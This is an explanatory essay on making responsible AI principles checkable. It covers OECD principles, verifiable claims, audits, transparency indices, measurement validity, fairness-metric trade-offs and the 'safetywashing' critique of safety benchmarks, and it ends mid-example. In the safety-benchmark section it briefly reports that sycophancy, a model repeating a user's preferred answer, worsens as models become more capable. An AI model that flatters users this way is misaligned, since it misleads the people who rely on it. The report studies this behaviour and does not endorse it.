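# From responsible AI principles to verifiable practice: shared norms and standardised evaluation

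## Responsible AI principles and the proposal to make them checkable

Responsible AI is a broad name for efforts to develop and use artificial intelligence safely and fairly, with someone answerable for the results. Over roughly the past decade, companies, governments, professional societies and campaign groups have written down what they think this requires, usually as a list of general principles such as "AI systems should be fair". Readers can learn from these principles what an organisation has promised, but not whether it has kept the promise, because a sentence like "our systems are fair" does not specify a system, a kind of fairness or a test. Researchers and officials have therefore proposed common methods of evaluation, with measurements that stay meaningful as the technology changes, so that outsiders can check an organisation's claims.

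### What the published principles have in common

A prominent set of principles comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental forum that now has 38 member countries. Its ministers adopted the OECD AI Principles in May 2019. All 36 member countries at the time signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, later counted 47 adhering governments in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*.

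The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, among which the OECD counts fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Under the fourth of these, AI systems should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and should not pose "unreasonable safety and/or security risks". The drafters set no threshold for "unreasonable" and named no test. They wanted a text flexible enough to last in a fast-moving field, and the OECD has revised it only twice, in 2023 and 2024, partly to account for generative AI. An OECD recommendation is also not legally binding, though governments that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to follow it.

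In the same document, the OECD more concretely asks governments to promote global technical standards for trustworthy AI, develop internationally comparable indicators, and gather evidence on how far they have put the principles into effect. It has since added due diligence guidance for businesses in February 2026 and a policy toolkit for governments in June, both listed on its page *AI Risk & Accountability*.

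Many other organisations had already published AI principles when the OECD did. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of guidelines, 88% of them issued after 2016, and sorted their contents by theme. Private companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34, while no African or South American country had produced one, so any agreement the study found was among a fairly narrow group of countries. Eleven values recurred, five of them in more than half of the documents, but none appeared in all 84.

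| Principle | Documents, out of 84 | Some of the ideas that Jobin and colleagues grouped under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | disclosure, explainability, communication |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, non-discrimination, access, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | safety, security, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | liability, accountability, integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |

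The right-hand column matters as much as the counts, because a company that promises to remove bias from its training data and a campaign group that wants people to be able to appeal against automated decisions would both add to the 68. Jobin and colleagues reported that the issuers diverged on how to interpret each principle, why it mattered, which issues and actors it covered, and how to put it into practice. On transparency, some wanted developers to publish source code and others wanted them to disclose a system's limitations. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, whereas technical solutions came mostly from companies. Some demands also conflicted. Larger and more diverse datasets might reduce bias, but they are hard to reconcile with giving individuals more control over their data.

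In *From What to How* (2019), Morley, Floridi and colleagues compared several leading sets of principles, including the OECD's. They called the consensus fragile because each set used slightly different terms, which made it hard to be sure that they meant the same thing. The number of guidelines has kept growing. *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (2024) draws on a later survey of 200 documents from more than 30 countries.

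### Mittelstadt's objection

The best-known challenge to this activity came from the Oxford researcher Brent Mittelstadt. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) starts by comparing AI guidelines with medical ethics, which many of them had come to resemble in relying on a few broad principles. Mittelstadt thought the resemblance misleading because medicine has much else to make its principles work. Doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, and have a formal duty to act in the patient's interest. They inherit a long tradition of norms about good conduct. Ethics committees, professional boards and codes of practice turn the broad principles into day-to-day requirements, and a doctor who ignores them can be sued or lose their licence. He argued that AI developers had no equivalent of any of this. They come from many disciplines, and most work for companies whose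 first duty is to shareholders.

He argues in part that fairness and dignity are what philosophers call essentially contested concepts. People can interpret them in conflicting ways, each rational and sincere, and each interpretation leads to different requirements in practice. Two companies can therefore endorse the same principle and build to incompatible specifications. Agreement on a principle also does not justify any particular requirement derived from it. In his view, every step from principle to norm to technical specification needs its own justification.

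He also doubted that written commitments change behaviour. He cited a meta-analysis which found that having a code of conduct had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation had made the code part of its culture and actively enforced it.

Mittelstadt asked for documentation of models and datasets, independent ethical auditing and possibly licences for the developers of high-risk systems, rather than better metrics. He also warned against oversimplifying hard ethical questions to make them computable. His work gives those who want checkable principles a reason to go beyond principles alone, but his warning applies to how they do it.

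Parts of his account are now out of date. Several jurisdictions now have binding rules on AI, such as the European Union's AI Act. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies and found that practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI, that the work had become more professional and routine, and that more companies used toolkits and guidelines. But many practitioners still lacked training, support from their organisation, or tools that suited their product. About two thirds of the studies relied on interviews, and only nine included participants from Asia, so they are good evidence of what people in mostly Western companies report doing, but much weaker evidence of whether the resulting systems are fairer or safer.

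### Terms and institutions

People discussing how to check AI systems use several terms that are easy to confuse. Suppose a company sells software that screens job applications and has published the principle that it treats applicants fairly.

An evaluation is a planned way to gather evidence about an AI system's properties or effects. The company might spend a month running the software on old applications, reading its rankings and interviewing recruiters who use it. A benchmark is narrower. It consists of a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. The company's benchmark could be 2,000 sample applications that experienced recruiters have already marked as qualified or unqualified. A metric is the rule that turns observations into a number or category, such as the difference between the percentages of qualified women and qualified men whom the software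 shortlists.

If several makers of such software come to expect one another to report that difference, they have a shared norm, which is an expectation about how to do evaluation that several institutions accept, whether or not it is a written rule. The norm becomes a technical standard when a recognised standards body adopts a documented specification for it through a formal process. The specification might set the formula and a minimum sample size. An audit is a formal review of whether an organisation or system conforms to stated requirements. The auditor may never run the software, and may instead check the company's records to see whether it carried out the evaluation it described and acted on the results. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji and colleagues (2020) proposed that, in the absence of more formal standards, companies audit their own systems against their declared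 principles before release.

The meaning of "evaluation" varies. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses it for a single set of tasks for a model and notes in a footnote that others call this a benchmark.

Six kinds of institution are involved. Developers build AI systems and know the most about them. Government institutes study how to test advanced AI and publish guidance on it; the network just mentioned links the institutes of nine countries and the European Union. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), negotiate and adopt technical standards. Regulators apply binding law, such as the AI Act. Third-party evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, test systems they neither develop nor buy. Civil society groups speak up for people affected by AI, as Amnesty International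 and Access Now did in a 2018 declaration on discrimination in machine learning.

### The argument in seven premises

Several groups have contributed to the idea that common evaluation could make principles checkable. Brundage and colleagues argued in 2020 that developers should make claims about AI that others can verify. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wanted more research towards common, or at least comparable and replicable, evaluation methods, and its *Standardize Evaluations As Appropriate* (2024) called the development of standards critical to that end. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) looked at how safety testing had matured in transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals. They concluded that AI metrics must apply to real-world performance, that researchers must keep refining them,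 and that the field must establish institutions and norms for evaluation.

Recent versions of the proposal put more emphasis on markets and policy. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that a company that invests heavily in safety and fairness currently cannot prove it to buyers, who see the same marketing language everywhere and discount all of it equally. They propose independent certification of the outcomes of systems in use, rather than of the processes a company followed in building them. Tiedrich (2026), in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, expects better evaluation to help governments decide faster and with more confidence, whichever approach to regulation they prefer. IDinsight's *Governing AI* (2026) reports that officials at two United Nations meetings on AI in Geneva in 2026 repeatedly raised the lack of a dependable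 way to evaluate the systems they deal with. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

These authors differ over who should do the checking and what should follow from it, but they share a core argument with seven premises. It concludes that common evaluation frameworks and durable metrics can turn responsible AI principles into claims that outsiders can verify. Even if a company's software fails the test, the company has made a checkable claim, and outsiders have learned something true about it.

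1. Developers can restate a principle as specific claims. "Our software treats applicants fairly" might become "version 3 shortlists qualified women and qualified men for office jobs at rates within two percentage points of each other". This is a verifiable claim: it concerns a named system, and someone other than its author can check it against evidence.

2. Metrics exist that measure the property claimed. The concept that evaluators want to measure, here fair treatment, is the construct. The gap in shortlisting rates has to be a sound measure of that construct, and not just of something nearby that happens to be easy to count.

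3. Common protocols make results comparable. A protocol is the full procedure of an evaluation, down to the test items, the settings and the scoring. If two vendors test their software on different applications, a buyer cannot tell whether the better score reflects better software or an easier sample.

4. The metrics stay meaningful over time. Vendors learn what the test contains and may tune their products to it, and the products themselves change. A two-point gap measured next year has to mean what it means today.

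5. Someone independent can check the results. This takes an examiner with no stake in the answer, and also enough access to the software, the data and the records to notice if the vendor's figure is wrong.

6. Institutions can agree on how to do all this. Vendors, evaluators and governments need not share every value, but they do have to settle on claims, metrics and protocols closely enough that one of them can use another's results.

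7. They have reason to comply. Testing costs money and can turn up bad news. Something, whether law, the demands of customers or concern for reputation, has to make it worthwhile anyway.

Some of the premises matter more than others. Verification is impossible without a specific claim. Without a common protocol, an outsider could still confirm what one vendor says about its own product, but could not rank that product against a rival's. If only the last premise fails, sound methods exist, but the companies with the most to hide do not use them.

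## Restating a principle as a claim that can be verified

The most basic of the seven premises is that developers can restate a principle as specific claims. Much of the case for trying comes from Brundage and colleagues' *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which grew out of a workshop in April 2019. They wanted AI developers to earn trust as aircraft makers do. They pointed out that passengers rely on the technology, norms, laws and institutions that surround flying, rather than on a manufacturer's publicity about safety.

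Brundage and colleagues define a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement for which people can offer evidence and arguments about how likely it is to be true. This is looser than formal verification in computer science, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program has some property, given certain assumptions. They expected most claims about AI to fall short of certainty, but they insisted that a claim could turn out to be wrong. A company's figure for its shortlisting gap meets this requirement, but "we care about fairness" does not, because no observation would count against it.

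"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" sorts the tools for making and checking verifiable claims about AI into three families. Institutional mechanisms act on people and their incentives. They include audits by outsiders who may see confidential material, red teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws), cash rewards for reporting bias or safety problems, and shared records of incidents. Software mechanisms provide evidence about a particular system through audit trails of how a developer built and deployed it, research into how it reaches its outputs, and training methods that protect private data. Hardware mechanisms are chips with secure areas for data and models, precise accounting of the computing power a project used, and public money for academics who need computing power to test companies' claims.

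One claim may need several of these. If an auditor tests version 3 of a hiring product, customers still need to know that they are running version 3. Remote attestation can help. A device cryptographically signs a measurement of its own software, and someone elsewhere can then confirm which version it is running.

### The parts of a checkable claim

Suppose the company from the earlier example publishes the statement "our hiring assistant treats applicants fairly". The company must settle at least seven questions before an outsider can check this claim.

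| Part | What the company has to decide | One possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Which product, on which underlying model, with which settings? | Version 3.2, with the model and default settings it shipped with |
| Property | Fair in what respect, and to whom? | Qualified women and qualified men have equal chances of reaching the shortlist |
| Conditions of use | Which jobs, where, and who makes the final decision? | Office jobs in Britain, with a recruiter choosing from the shortlist |
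| Measure | What does the company count? | The difference between the percentages of qualified women and qualified men shortlisted |
| Threshold | How large a difference is acceptable? | Two percentage points |
| Evidence | What data support the figure, and who can inspect them? | Results on past applications from 12,000 qualified women and 12,000 qualified men, open to an outside auditor |
| Exclusions | What did nobody test? | Age, ethnicity and disability; other jobs; the wording of job advertisements; recruiters' final choices |

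The full claim might then read, "With default settings, version 3.2 of our hiring assistant shortlists qualified women and qualified men for office jobs in Britain at rates within two percentage points of each other. We measured this on 24,000 past applications, which our auditor can inspect. We did not test for differences by age, ethnicity or disability, and the claim does not cover recruiters' final choices."

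The word "fairly" does not settle any of these choices, including which of several competing measures of fairness to use. Data alone cannot settle the threshold either. If 50,000 qualified women a year apply through the software, a gap of two percentage points in men's favour means that about 1,000 of these women miss a shortlist they would have reached at the men's rate. Someone has to decide whether that is tolerable and defend the decision.

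The threshold also determines how much evidence the company needs. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 applications in its original benchmark come from qualified people, half of them women. The software shortlists 400 of the 500 women (80%) and 405 of the 500 men (81%). The measured gap is one point, apparently well inside the limit, but a different sample of applicants would have given a somewhat different result by chance. The usual 95% margin of error for a difference between two rates is

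1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.81 × 0.19 / 500) ≈ 0.049

or about five percentage points. The true gap could therefore be almost six points, and the company has no grounds for claiming two. With about 12,000 qualified applicants of each sex, the margin shrinks to one point, and a measured gap of one point just supports the claim.

### Why a finding does not carry over

The entries for version, conditions and exclusions limit how far anyone may stretch a result. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, call the area inside those limits the evaluation boundary. They are writing about licensed bodies that would assess AI systems, but the idea applies to any claim. Their boundary covers:

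- the version, its components and the other systems connected to it
- its purpose, permitted and excluded uses, and operating environment
- the users, the people affected, and which decisions humans make
- the data and outside tools that materially influence the results
- the controls and oversight in place
- whatever the evaluators left out, and how that limits their conclusion

"From responsible AI principles to verifiable practice" recommends that evaluators attach findings to a defined service or decision process rather than to a developer, model family or brand, because a system's performance and risks can change with its configuration, its setting and the way an institution uses it.

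The hiring assistant might run on a language model from another firm. When that firm updates its model, the assistant may rank applicants differently even though the hiring company has not changed its own code. Kalkar and colleagues would require a reassessment. They also would not automatically apply the finding to a new setting. A hospital might use the same version 3.2 to screen nurses, whose applications list different qualifications, and might let the software reject people before a recruiter sees their applications. The two-point figure could still hold there, but it would be untested.

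This rule is expensive for a vendor that updates its product every month, especially as Kalkar and colleagues want checks to continue after release, using incident reports and real-world use. They limit the burden by reserving independent verification for uses risky enough to justify it. The same model might need it for screening job applicants but not for drafting emails.

### Claims about outcomes, process and disclosure

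The two-point claim is about an outcome, which is how the product treats applicants. The company could instead make a claim about process, such as "we run this test before every release, and a named manager must approve the result", or about disclosure, such as "we publish every result within 30 days".

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. A company can test every release and publish the results on time, but still ship a product with a ten-point gap. Software might also treat women and men alike even though nobody at the company checked.

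These claims also differ in how hard they are to check. Anyone with a web browser can see whether the company published its results. To check the process, an auditor needs internal records and probably interviews with staff. To check the outcome, the auditor needs the software and a large set of applications. Outsiders will therefore probably check disclosure most often, though it is the least direct evidence of how applicants fare.

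Claims about process also need a date, because companies revise their procedures. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that a third-party review found leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The text did not specify what would count as keeping a commitment. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to define this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by dividing the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt, and writing criteria for each. For example, a company earned the point for "empowering" its trust and safety team if it publicly identified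 such a team and documented that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks, which only Google and Inflection did.

The researchers used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

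Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Wang and colleagues give the average score for this commitment as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The difference comes from Palantir, which has zero in the text and full marks in the table. Readers can trace the error because the researchers published every score.

A zero meant that the scorers had found too little public evidence, not that the company had broken its commitment. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Some high scores were also misleading. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that made no models for generating them received the points anyway. The average among the eight companies that did make such models was 84%.

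The indicator on protecting children is more troubling. Meta earned the point by working with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company also acted against the commitment, because the commitment included no standard for weighing the two. They came to doubt that such broad commitments were meaningful.

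Salesforce left out the system, in terms of the table above. It cited its programme of rewards for people who report security flaws, but got no point because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

Wang and colleagues showed that outsiders can make a vague promise more precise after a company has made it. But the outsiders then choose the tests, and a company with a low score can fairly reply that it never agreed to them. The researchers recommended making future commitments precise from the start by specifying a goal and what evidence would be sufficient. They also wanted commitments to suit each company's role and come with public progress reports.

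### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids part of this difficulty because its researchers write their own questions. It covers developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others use to build products. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about the resources behind a model, the model itself and its use. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Two scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. The companies could then clarify or correct their disclosures, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

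Scorers agreed more often than in the White House study, and more specific wording probably helped. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point by clearly describing several capabilities, even if the list was incomplete. In 2025, it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. The two projects share some researchers and a general method, so they are not independent tests of the approach.

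The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Twelve companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test material. Most of these companies therefore made claims about performance without giving others the evidence to check them.

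The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two years' scores are not directly comparable. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers derived the remaining 36 from older ones. The set of companies also changed. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's summary page for the project, reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%. This drop affects the comparison because companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the rest, partly because they could reveal information that was not already public.

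Individual answers are better evidence of a decline. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

This index scores companies on disclosure, not on good conduct. A developer that published alarming risk evaluation results would score as well on that indicator as one that published reassuring results.

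### Accountability, dignity and what checking leaves out

Accountability is harder to measure than shortlisting rates. In the Index, Wan and colleagues gave it three indicators: whether the developer has a body that reviews important issues before deployment, whether it discloses a policy protecting whistleblowers, and what commitments it has made to governments. A developer could satisfy all three and still leave a rejected job applicant with nowhere to complain.

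The hiring company could get closer to what the applicant needs by promising that an employee with the power to reverse a rejection will review any complaint within 14 days, and by publishing how often reviewers change the result. An auditor can check both from the records. But if reviewers reverse only 1% of the rejections they review, the software may be accurate or the reviews may be perfunctory. To tell which, the auditor would have to read some of the cases and use judgement.

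Mittelstadt's point about contested concepts applies fully to dignity, because people disagree about what would count as respecting it. One job applicant may find it degrading for software to rank her at all. Another may object only if it analyses her face in a video interview, and may otherwise prefer it to a prejudiced recruiter. The company can make checkable promises that the product does not analyse faces and that a person reads every application before rejecting it. Neither promise would satisfy the first applicant, and a better test would not help, because she disagrees with the company's idea of dignity.

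Some critics would go further and argue that organisations tend to neglect what matters in favour of what can be checked. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that narrow properties are easier to verify, while general ones usually matter more to society. The hiring company might give its engineers a target for the gap between women and men while nobody looks at how the software treats disabled applicants. The marketing department might then advertise the product as "verified fair". Meta's point for protecting children is a small example of this substitution, with partnerships serving as a proxy for children's safety. Wan and colleagues also noticed that almost all of IBM's disclosures copied the format of their sample answers. That may simply have made the report clearer, but a company interested only in its score would do the same.

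A partial claim still constrains the company. Once it has promised a two-point gap, it cannot ship a version with a five-point gap without breaking the promise or publicly withdrawing it. Specific questions also make it clear when a company hasn't answered, as with OpenAI's computing provider, and they may change what companies do. Wan and colleagues report that their index led some companies to make new disclosures about protecting model weights, and eight of the 13 now describe their measures against theft. This is evidence of more disclosure, but not necessarily of better security.

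The reply is convincing as long as the company treats its claims as covering only parts of the principle and publishes what they exclude alongside them. If the company states that it "did not test for differences by disability", disability groups know which test to demand, whereas they can't see that gap if it says only "Our assistant is verified fair". Under these conditions, the first premise holds for much of fairness and some of accountability, but it holds for dignity only where people already agree on what dignity requires.

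Even a well-made claim needs someone to act on it. Brundage and colleagues warned that consumers may never ask for the evidence, and that people harmed by a false claim may lack the power to force a correction. They concluded that regulation would also be necessary.

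## Choosing a metric that measures what the principle means

An auditor can confirm that the hiring company's gap in shortlisting rates is below two percentage points without knowing whether that gap is a good measure of fairness. The second premise is that sound measures of properties like fairness exist. Social scientists have worked for decades on how to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and democracy. Their methods, known as measurement theory, now inform much of the research on evaluating AI.

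### From a concept to a number

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework from political science that separates four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word such as "fairness". The systematised concept is an explicit definition of what evaluators will look for. The instrument is the procedure for finding it, including any scoring rules and instructions for human judges. The measurements are the resulting numbers.

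Their main example is text that demeans social groups. Evaluators first choose which groups to cover and what counts as demeaning. Drawing on linguistics and social psychology, they might choose patterns such as comparing a group to animals or a disease, and define the amount of demeaning text as the number of times these patterns occur. They build the instrument only after making these decisions, by choosing people to mark the text, writing guidelines for them and running pilot studies. Finally, they apply it to a sample of the system's outputs.

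Separating the definition from the instrument lets people without technical training help debate the definition. For instance, disabled people might point out that the list omits calling them "inspirational". Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, relied on crowdworkers who had only a general definition of a stereotype and had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counted.

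The hiring company has taken all four steps. It started with fair treatment, defined it as equal chances for qualified women and qualified men, built a test from 24,000 past applications, and measured a gap of one point. But experienced recruiters decided which of those applicants were qualified. If they underrated women, they marked only the strongest women as qualified. The software could then pass the test by shortlisting these women at the same rate as qualified men, while rejecting many capable women whom the recruiters had marked as unqualified.

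*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes software used in American healthcare to choose patients for programmes offering extra care. Its developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs but predicted future costs instead. Black patients often had less access to care, so less had been spent on them than on equally ill white patients. In one such system, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

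### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing agree, while construct validity is the degree to which they measure the intended concept. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate the difference with height. If you measure a person repeatedly with a ruler, the results will vary slightly, but the errors tend to cancel out in the average. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, and men do it more often and by more, so averaging more profiles doesn't remove the error.

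Poor reliability is often easy to spot. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years of experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a statistical model of teacher effectiveness. His teaching almost certainly did not change that much. Poor validity can go unnoticed because the wrong answer may be stable. The hiring test could show a one-point gap every time and still rest on recruiters' prejudices.

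Unreliable and invalid measures also call for different remedies. According to *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), researchers whose bias measure is unreliable may have the right idea and need only a better way to carry it out. A measure that is reliable but invalid may still be useful for studying another kind of bias.

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of evidence for validity. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the shortlisting gap.

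| Kind of validity | Question | A check on the hiring test |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Experienced recruiters read a sample of shortlists |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Disability groups point out that it omits disability |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same concept? | A second panel marks the applications without seeing names |
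| Discriminant | Does it avoid measuring something else? | Auditors check that the gap is not small merely because the software shortlists almost everyone |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts outside the test? | Versions with larger gaps attract more complaints from women |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already know about the concept? | The gap widens when engineers train the software on the records of a firm that favoured men |
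| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Employers stop looking for other kinds of discrimination |

A measure can do well on some of these and badly on others, so validity is a matter of degree. Validity also depends on what people use the measure for.

### Why fairness metrics conflict

Even with perfect data, the company would have to choose between several reasonable measures of fairness. Four quantities are involved:

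- The base rate, p, is the share of a group's applicants who are qualified.
- The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of qualified applicants whom the software shortlists. The company's two-point claim compares this rate for women and men.
- Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of unqualified applicants whom the software shortlists.

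The first three determine the fourth. Among N applicants, pN are qualified, and the software shortlists TPR × pN of them. For every qualified person on the shortlist, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified ones. Multiplying these gives the number of unqualified people on the shortlist, and dividing by the (1 − p)N unqualified applicants gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, A and B, and half of group A but a fifth of group B are qualified. The software's true positive rate and precision are both 0.8 for each group.

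| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500, or 20% | 40 of 800, or 5% |
| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 50% | 20% |

Qualified people have the same chance of being shortlisted in both groups, and shortlisted people are equally likely to be qualified in both groups. But an unqualified person from group A is four times as likely to be shortlisted as one from group B. The company could raise group B's false positive rate to 20% by shortlisting another 120 unqualified people, but then only half of the shortlisted people from group B would be qualified. As long as the base rates differ, the company cannot equalise all three measures unless the software never shortlists an unqualified applicant.

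*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses an equivalent equation to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have received a high-risk score. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were right, because the groups reoffended at different rates in the data, 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With those rates, the equation implies that even if COMPAS had the same precision and true positive rate for both groups, its false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

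*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result about three conditions for scores that represent probabilities. First, within each group, 70% of the people with a score of 70% should go on to reoffend, and likewise for every other score. Second, people who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups. Third, people who do not reoffend should also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or both groups reoffend at the same rate, and they can nearly hold only if one of those cases nearly holds. The theorem also applies to scores from a human judge, so replacing the software with people would not remove the conflict.

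Someone therefore has to choose a metric. Qualified applicants have most reason to care about the true positive rate, and recruiters about precision. A regulator might instead want the software to shortlist the same share of each group. Chouldechova considers this measure well suited to employment, but the software in the example fails it by 30 points. Jacobs and Wallach argue that choosing a metric is a choice between values, and that mathematical language can hide this choice from the people it affects.

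The base rates also need checking before anyone treats them as facts about the groups. COMPAS's developers counted a new arrest as reoffending, so the figures partly reflect whom the police arrest. In hiring, a gap in qualifications may similarly reflect how recruiters marked the applications.

The company can still make a verifiable claim. If it publishes the base rate, precision and true positive rate for each group, anyone can use the equation to calculate the false positive rate it left out.

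### How well existing benchmarks hold up

Most AI benchmarks have little evidence of validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Without such estimates or tests, readers cannot tell a real difference between models from the kind of chance variation that undermined the hiring company's first test.

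One common weakness was how researchers picked questions. Some reused human exams, which can be misleading. An exam that students sit without a calculator uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it may not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues also examined GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They considered it generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but were more doubtful about its use as a test of logical reasoning. They recommend that benchmark designers define the concept they want to measure, measure its parts separately, and test for unrelated skills that might affect the score. For example, a model that knows the right answer may fail because it did not use the required format.

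The review covers what researchers reported, and a benchmark may be valid even if its designers never demonstrated its validity. It also omits benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review. In most cases one expert coded each paper, and when two experts coded a sample of 46, their agreement was only moderate.

Some fairness metrics have more basic faults. *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) summarises the team's earlier work on recommender systems, which suggest things like jobs, products or scientific papers. Researchers have used more than 30 metrics to judge whether these systems are fair. Some fail on certain inputs because they divide by zero. Others are meant to run from 0 (fairest) to 1 (least fair) but can only produce scores between, say, 0.3 and 0.6, so a score of 0.5 looks middling but is close to the worst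 possible result. Several give scores near zero however unfair the system is, so a company could in good faith report an excellent score for an unfair system.

They also found that group metrics could not replace individual ones. A job site might serve men and women equally well on average while giving some people of each sex much worse recommendations than others.

Rampisela and colleagues corrected some of the faulty formulas and rescaled them so that 0 and 1 represent the fairest and least fair cases. They want anyone proposing a metric to establish which inputs break it, its range, what produces its highest and lowest scores, how sensitive it is to change, and whether it duplicates an existing metric. Their evidence comes only from recommender systems, but a company could apply these checks to almost any metric before publishing a result.

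### Safety benchmarks and general capability

A metric can be mathematically sound and still measure the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measured anything beyond a model's general capability. For each of 26 chat models, the paper combined results from a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then compared that score with the model's results on safety benchmarks.

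Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 82% for ETHICS, which tests whether they recognise everyday moral considerations. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Most of the bias benchmarks and tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) had low or negative correlations with capability. Sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, got worse as models became more capable.

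Ren and colleagues worried that a company could train a bigger model and present its higher score as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing. When a benchmark's scores correlate highly with general capability, a better score is poor evidence of safety work in particular. The benchmark may still be valid, since more capable models may really repeat fewer misconceptions. A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good.

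The choice of formula can create the same problem. Suppose a company promises that its model is honest about its uncertainty. Model A answers 60% of questions correctly and always reports 60% confidence, which fulfils the promise exactly. Model B answers 90% correctly but always reports 100% confidence. The Brier score, a common metric, averages the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better.

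- Model A: 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24
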